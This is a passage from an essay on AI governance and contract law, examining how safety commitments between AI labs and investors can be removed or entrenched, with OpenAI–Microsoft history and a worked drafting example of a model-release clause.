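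The nonprofit therefore gained in ordinary outcomes but lost in the extraordinary ones that the cap was meant for. This calculation is rough. If all the claims had grown by 20% a year, the break-even point would have reached about $750 billion after four increases. Later investors would also have had claims, and some might have refused to invest under a cap, which would have left the company smaller. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit, testified that the new structure attracts a broader range of investors and so makes the mission more likely to succeed.

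When the deal closed, Fortune reported critics' objection that profits meant for a charitable purpose might now go to investors, founders and employees. The nonprofit's board was the natural party to raise it during the negotiations, but most of its members also sat on the company's board. Until recently the nonprofit had no full-time employees, according to Luciano-Adams. It could hire advisers, but it had no staff to estimate what the cap might be worth. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were more independent, and they obtained the safety terms.

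### New companies and moved assets

OpenAI never had to amend the cap separately, because the terms changed each time it replaced the company that investors owned. In 2023 it replaced OpenAI LP, which dated from 2019, with OpenAI Global, LLC, and the 20% increases came with that change. The move to a public benefit corporation in 2025 ended the caps. A new company needs new documents, so anyone who wants to keep an old clause has to ask for it again.

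A promise can also become harder to enforce when the organization that made it transfers its assets. After forming OpenAI LP, OpenAI transferred "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all of its employees to the for-profit side. Suppose the nonprofit had promised a donor in 2016 that it would never release a model without outside tests. After the transfer, the models and staff would have been at a company that had not signed the promise. A court might still have held that company to it because the nonprofit controlled the company, but the donor would first have had to win that argument.

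A drafter can close this gap by making the promise cover the lab's affiliates and successors, and by prohibiting any transfer of a model unless the recipient signs the same promise. If the safety clause is in a charter, it also needs the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In 1989, preferred shareholders of Warner Communications had a right to vote on charter changes that harmed them, but a Delaware court held that this gave them no vote on a merger that replaced their shares. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex planned to merge into its own subsidiary, which would have eliminated its preferred shareholders' rights. Those shareholders did get a vote, because their charter included those words.

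### Microsoft's cloud exclusivity

Commercial clauses end in the same ways, but the party that wants the change usually has to give something in return. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI products that customers reach through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) had to run on Microsoft's cloud, with an exception for US national security. Other products could run on any cloud, according to a summary of the terms by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer.

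On February 27, 2026, OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, its platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, as Foley recounts. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing in the announcements changed the terms between them.

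OpenAI thought its contract with Microsoft permitted the Amazon deal, and Microsoft disagreed, according to The Information. The dispute may have been about whether Frontier counted as an API product, but the companies have not published the wording. Microsoft did not sue. Satya Nadella and Altman met several times instead, and on April 27 their companies announced an amendment that lets OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud.

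In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI's products will still appear first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.

Microsoft also made a large concession by accepting a cap on OpenAI's payments. The Information's *OpenAI to Save $97B in Microsoft Deal* (2026) put OpenAI's saving at $97 billion. As a major shareholder, Microsoft gets part of that back through the value of its stake, about $26 billion if it still owned 27%. Outsiders can't tell which company got the better deal, but Microsoft clearly got something in return for giving up its exclusivity. It had learned of the possible breach from a public announcement, it stood to lose cloud customers to Amazon, and it could afford a long lawsuit.

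Suppose the October agreement had also required six weeks of outside testing before OpenAI sold any new agent product, and OpenAI had asked to drop this requirement in the same talks. Microsoft would have lost no cloud customers by agreeing, and faster releases might have raised the value of its shares. Because OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature, Microsoft could still have charged for it. But Microsoft would have kept the payment, and the people the tests protected would have had no representative in the talks. With dozens of other terms to settle, Microsoft might well have agreed to drop the testing clause without asking for anything in return.

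The nonprofit was compensated for giving up the profit cap because it owned any profits above the cap. A testing requirement gives no one a similar claim to sell. The parties can give someone such a claim, but they have to do so when they sign the contract, while the lab still wants the investor's money.

### What makes removal harder

To make a safety clause last, a lab and an investor have to give up in advance some of their power to undo it.

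The parties can make a safety clause harder to amend by requiring an independent party's consent. Under section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, two parties who have promised a benefit to an outsider can normally change the promise until the outsider relies on it, sues over it, or accepts it at either party's request. But the contract can forbid such changes. A lab and an investor could therefore name a safety institute in the contract and provide that no change to the testing clause is valid without its written consent.

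OpenAI's safety committee has this kind of protection. Its powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, and a board can normally repeal its own resolutions. However, the memorandum with the California Attorney General cites this resolution by date and requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right". The two could normally cancel their own contract, but doing so would presumably breach the memorandum, which OpenAI can't end without the state's written consent.

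An independent party can block good changes as well as bad ones. An understaffed institute, for example, might take half a year to approve a better test. The parties can limit this problem by requiring the institute's consent only for changes that weaken the clause. The institute also needs money, and it becomes less independent if the lab provides it. The parties should also name a successor in case the institute closes.

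Requiring delay and public notice before an amendment takes effect is less burdensome. Suppose outside tests take six weeks, and any amendment that weakens the testing clause takes effect 90 days after the lab publishes it. A lab with a finished model would get it to market sooner by running the tests than by amending the clause. The notice period must be longer than the tests for this to work. A lab that plans ahead could still publish the amendment when it starts training the model, so the notice must also reach someone who can object, such as a regulator or a large customer.

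Delay is a problem when a clause turns out to be harmful. If the contract required the lab to give its model to a tester whose computers proved insecure, 90 more days of compliance could let someone steal the model. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but the lab would be tempted to call ordinary problems emergencies. Publishing amendments can also reveal product plans to competitors.

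A clause in the corporate charter is harder to remove than one in a contract. In Delaware, the board has to propose a charter amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares normally have to approve it, though the charter can set a higher threshold. But those shareholders may profit from removing the clause. By default, the same rule applies even to giving up a company's status as a public benefit corporation, which required a two-thirds vote until 2020. A lab can prevent shareholders from removing the clause on their own by issuing one special share to a safety trustee and requiring its holder's consent to any change in the clause, including a change by merger.

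This makes mistakes slow to correct, because a listed company may need months to organize a shareholder vote. Investors may also pay less for shares in a company that they can't fully control. If they paid 2% less per share in a $10 billion funding round, the lab would have to issue about $204 million worth of extra shares to raise the same amount.

Finally, a contract can provide that certain promises survive its termination, as confidentiality clauses usually do. This matters most when one side keeps something dangerous after the relationship ends. For example, a survival term could require an investor with a copy of a model's weights to keep guarding them after its license expires. The term protects the promise from termination and expiry, but the parties can still amend or waive it.

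If a safety duty lasts indefinitely, an investor that no longer earns anything from a model would still have to pay for security and audits, and the lab would have less reason to check on a former partner. Courts are also wary of duties that last forever, so the duty needs an end point. For stored weights, that could be when an outside auditor confirms that the investor has deleted every copy.

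## Drafting and testing one clause from start to finish

Suppose an investor agrees to buy $2 billion of new shares in an AI lab, a Delaware corporation based in California. It will pay in four tranches of $500 million, one each January from 2027 to 2030, and will end up with 4% of a company worth $50 billion. The investor asks for a safety clause in the investors' rights agreement, and the lab's lawyers propose this:

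> The Company intends to use reasonable efforts to develop artificial intelligence safely, as the Board of Directors determines in its sole discretion.

### Where the weak clause fails

| Question | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a promise? | Fails | "Intends" describes a plan, and the lab may change its plans |
| Who judges compliance? | Fails | The lab's own board, with a discretion that a California court might not limit (*Third Story Music v. Waits*) |
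| What triggers the clause? | Fails | The clause has no test, model or date |
| Who decides unforeseen cases? | Fails | The same board |
| Who can detect a breach and sue? | Fails | The lab owes nobody a report, and only the investor could sue |
| What does a breach cost? | Fails | Nothing, since the investor must still make every remaining payment |
| How easily can someone remove the clause? | Fails | The board can lower its idea of "safely" at any meeting, without an amendment |

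Changing "intends to" to "shall" would help very little, because the lab could still comply by doing whatever its board thought was enough. Also deleting "in its sole discretion" would give the investor a real promise, but to prove a breach the investor would probably have to show that the directors hadn't honestly believed their efforts were reasonable.

Start-ups often promise more than this about data security. The model investors' rights agreement from the NVCA (2025), the US venture capital trade body, has an optional cybersecurity covenant. It provides that the company "shall", within 180 days, use commercially reasonable efforts to do five listed things, such as restricting access to confidential data and training its staff. Another covenant, on a tax benefit for shareholders, lets the board put the company's interests first, but only in its "good-faith business judgment".

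The ban on bribery in the same agreement is a better template for a safety clause. The company promises that it and its subsidiaries will not pay bribes. It must also stop and remedy any violation it knows of, answer investors' questions about compliance, and promptly report any enforcement action. Bribery is already illegal, so a company gives up little by agreeing to this. A lab that promises not to release a dangerous model may give up something lawful and profitable, so it will bargain much harder.

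### What investors have published

No public AI safety side letter or investor agreement from 2025 or 2026 appears to restrict a lab's releases. Private ones may do so, and the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement could include a restriction that no one has noticed.

The closest published texts are statements of principle. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* commits the firm to ensuring that its companies identify risks "such as potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" and take steps to reduce them. Radical Ventures, which invests only in AI, based its published framework for assessing start-ups on the checks it makes before investing. An earlier set of commitments for investors and start-ups was voluntary, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). A lab that ignored any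 of these would breach a contract only if its investor had also written them into one.

Model contracts now cover AI, mostly through warranties, which are promises that stated facts about the company are true. Orrick's *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026) compares the NVCA's warranties with those of its British counterpart, the BVCA. The NVCA warranties mainly concern whether the company has used generative AI tools lawfully and without endangering its ownership of its intellectual property. The BVCA warranties go further and require that the company's AI systems do not pose a risk or cause harm. However, a warranty given in January 2027 describes the systems the lab has then, and the dangerous model may not exist until 2029.

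The lab could repeat the warranty before each of the four payments, but it would probably object to doing so. Kapen (2025), in *Milestone Money*, warns that repeating every warranty gives the investor extra chances to walk away, and prefers repeating only the fundamental ones, such as those about who owns the shares and the intellectual property. Investors may not plan to enforce a warranty in court anyway. According to a footnote in NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024), they don't expect to sue over good-faith statements that later prove wrong.

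### Building a stronger clause

Suppose the investor is most worried about a model that can break into computer networks. The first change replaces the whole sentence with a ban:

> The Company shall not release a Covered Model, or permit any subsidiary to release one, unless the Evaluator has certified in writing that the model scores below the Threshold in Schedule S, dated January 15, 2027.

Schedule S names the evaluator and defines covered models by the computing power used to train them. A model reaches the threshold if it takes control of at least four of 20 practice networks without human help. This fixes the first three failures because the lab has made a promise, someone other than its board judges compliance, and the ban depends on a number that a court can check. Because the lab needs a certificate before every release, it can't escape the ban by skipping the test.

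Investors already use this wording to control other decisions. In the sample covenants in Law Insider's *Matters Requiring Investor Director Approval*, the company "shall not" take listed actions without board approval that includes a majority of the directors elected by the preferred shareholders. Those directors would be a poor choice here, since the investors who elected them may profit from a release.

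The second change brings in an independent trustee, such as a nonprofit institute that owns no shares in the lab:

> The Evaluator shall send its full report to the Trustee and the Company at the same time. The Company shall not release the model for 14 days after the Evaluator sends the report, and for a further 60 days if the Trustee finds a serious risk the Threshold does not measure.

Someone outside the lab now learns the test results, which fixes half of the fifth failure. The 60-day delay fixes the fourth, because the trustee can use it on a model that passes the network test but does something alarming that nobody had thought to test for. The trustee's pay should not depend on the lab's success. Anthropic has the same rule for its own trustees.

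The investor needs this express right to a report because, under the NVCA form, investors waive their statutory right to inspect the company's records until the company goes public. The contractual inspection right they get instead doesn't cover trade secrets. The evaluator's confidentiality agreement must also allow the evaluator to send the report.

The third change repairs the rest of the fifth failure:

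> The Trustee is an intended third-party beneficiary of this Section and may enforce it, including by injunction, as though it were a party.

The wording follows a term in the NVCA form that protects underwriters, the banks that sell a company's shares at its stock market listing. Underwriters are not parties to the agreement, but they can enforce the investors' promise not to sell shares too soon after the listing. The trustee needs a similar right because the investor would profit from an early release and may not want to sue. The trustee also needs money to sue, so the lab might deposit $10 million for the trustee's legal costs when the first tranche arrives. The contract should cap any security the trustee has to post.

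The fourth change puts a price on a breach:

> If the Company breaches this Section, the Investor shall not make its next payment of $500 million until the Evaluator certifies that the Company has withdrawn the model and completed the tests.

An older version of the NVCA wording, preserved in UTEN Portugal's *Stock Purchase Agreement*, makes later payments depend on certification by either the board or the purchasers. Neither would work well here, because the board would be certifying its own company's compliance, and an investor who regretted the deal could refuse to certify in order to get out of it. According to Kapen, the 2025 form suggests certification by the board or a third party, so venture lawyers would not find it strange to name an outside evaluator.

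The safety clause should also specify that withholding a tranche under it does not count as a failure to pay. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes an optional term that converts an investor's preferred shares into common stock if the investor fails to pay a tranche. The investor would then lose its priority over common shareholders if the company were sold or closed down.

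This change only partly fixes the sixth failure. If the lab can raise the $500 million by selling shares to someone else at a 10% discount, the suspension costs it only about $56 million. The discount would have to be about 67% for the suspension to cost as much as a $1 billion gain from an early release. The suspension would deter a lab that was short of cash and had no other investors waiting, but for most labs the threat of an injunction would matter more.

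The last change protects the clause from its own parties:

> No amendment, waiver or termination of this Section takes effect without the Trustee's written consent. This Section survives a public listing. The Company shall not merge, or transfer a Covered Model, unless the other party assumes this Section.

This fixes the seventh failure. In the NVCA form, a term that names an investor can't be changed for that investor without its consent, and the new wording gives the trustee the same protection. A few of the form's covenants also outlast a listing. One of them requires any company that absorbs the start-up to take over its duty to cover directors' legal costs. Venture lawyers therefore already know how to write a promise that outlasts both a listing and a merger.

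A less rigid version would let shareholders change the clause by a very large majority. Anthropic's trust has a mechanism like this, and the required majority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that nobody can assess such a mechanism without knowing the percentages. A lab that chose this version should publish its percentages.

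### Five ways the stronger clause could fail

**The lab pays the evaluator.** An evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to report a score of three when the model deserves a four. The lab could pay a fixed sum to the trustee, perhaps $20 million a year, and the trustee could hire the evaluator for the whole four years. The contract could also bar the evaluator from doing other work for the lab. These terms would remove most of the lab's influence, but the evaluator may still be lenient to attract other labs as customers. The trustee could have a second evaluator repeat a few randomly chosen tests, which would at least expose gross leniency.

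**The threshold goes out of date.** By 2029, a model that anyone can download might be able to take control of 12 of the 20 practice networks. The ban would then block a model that scored five, even though criminals already had a better one. The schedule can avoid this by setting the threshold four networks above the score of the best free model. That limits the danger the lab adds, although the permitted score rises as free models improve.

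The practice networks will also stop resembling real ones. The evaluator could replace them each year with the trustee's approval, and the old test would apply until the new one was ready. The lab will reasonably worry that a "newer" test is actually stricter, so an arbitrator should settle that question within 30 days.

**The lab uses the model only internally.** If "release" means giving outsiders access, a model could score 15 and the lab could still use it for its own research for a year without breaching the clause. This could easily happen. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

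The clause could ban all use of an uncertified model except testing on isolated computers. A lab with a plan like Anthropic's would probably refuse. It might accept a narrower rule that allows internal use without internet access if it keeps complete logs for the evaluator. Breaches would still be hard to detect from outside, so the evaluator would need staff working inside the lab. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, so this demand may be realistic.

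**The lab no longer needs the money.** Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026. A suspended payment of $500 million would be less than 0.4% of that. Even a poorer lab could ignore the threat of suspension after January 2030, when the investor will have made its last payment.

The contract should state that the lab's duties continue after the last payment, and also if the lab refuses a payment, so that the trustee could still seek an injunction. A charter term that gives the trustee enough votes to replace the board after an uncertified release would also work in either case. The investor has to obtain both terms before the first payment.

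**A rival releases first.** Suppose the lab is holding back a model that scored six when a competitor starts selling one that scores ten. The lab loses customers, and its restraint now prevents much less harm because criminals can use the competitor's model. The contract could lift the ban once the evaluator has tested the rival's model and confirmed its score, which would at least prevent the lab from exaggerating that score. But if every lab had this exception, a dangerous release by the least careful lab would lift the ban for all of them.

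Drafting can't solve this problem, because the rival hasn't signed the contract. Similarly, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic won't slow down alone at the frontier and thinks the whole industry would have to take part.

### The case against strong clauses

A fixed rule will sometimes block a release that would do more good than harm. A model that can break into networks can also find weaknesses that hospitals need to repair. If the lab had to withhold it from everyone, the hospitals would stay exposed, perhaps to attackers using a different lab's model. The clause could allow a limited release to defenders whom the trustee approves, but someone would then have to check thousands of applicants, some of whom would lie.

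Strong clauses may also make capital more expensive. Suppose the clause has a one-in-five chance of delaying an important model, at a cost of $1 billion. The expected cost is $200 million, or 0.4% of the lab's value. The new investor bears only 4% of this, or $8 million, so it has little reason to demand a lower share price. The other shareholders, including the founders and employees, bear the remaining $192 million, so the investor has to persuade them. These figures are invented, and without a published deal of this kind there is no good way to estimate the real cost.

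Founders of the most sought-after labs can refuse this clause. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) reports that in a narrow part of the market, investors compete so intensely that founders can insist on their own terms. Labs with the most capable models are probably in that group, so the clause would be hardest to obtain from the labs where it matters most. Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025) notes that tougher terms can conflict with venture capital's "founder friendly" culture, though a few investors have begun to ask for them.

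Suspending the payment is itself risky. Foley & Lardner warn that disputes over tranches can lead to gridlock and even the failure of the company. A lab that unexpectedly lost $500 million might cut its safety staff before its sales staff. A grace period would reduce this risk. Kapen mentions 60 days for missed milestones, and a lab could use the same period to withdraw a model and finish its tests. Withdrawing the model wouldn't help if the lab had already published its weights.

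The trustee might misuse its powers. It could refuse to approve a better test until the lab funded the trustee's own research, or it could be too cautious, since it gains nothing from a release. The lab would also bear most of the losses from a mistaken injunction. If the order caused $400 million in losses and the contract capped the trustee's security at $10 million, the lab might recover only $10 million.

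Several limits would help, besides requiring the trustee's consent only for changes that weaken the clause. The contract could require the trustee to give written reasons for its decision within 30 days. If the trustee missed that deadline, the decision could pass to a substitute, so that silence counted as neither consent nor refusal. An arbitrator could remove a trustee that had acted in bad faith. But each limit also gives a determined lab another way to pressure a trustee that is doing its job.

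Competition law becomes a concern if several investors impose the same clause together. A shared clause would partly solve the problem of a rival releasing first, since every lab they funded would have to wait. But US law restricts agreements among competitors that limit what they sell or whom they deal with, and a good motive is not a complete defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because an industry cannot justify restricting competition on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

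A shared safety test is easier to defend than a ban on bidding, because labs that pass can still compete and the test needn't affect prices. It would be riskier for investors to agree not to fund any lab without the clause. It is safer for each investor to decide separately, perhaps starting from an optional clause in the NVCA forms, and for the evaluator to keep each lab's release plans secret from the other labs. But an investor that decides separately can drop the clause to win a deal.
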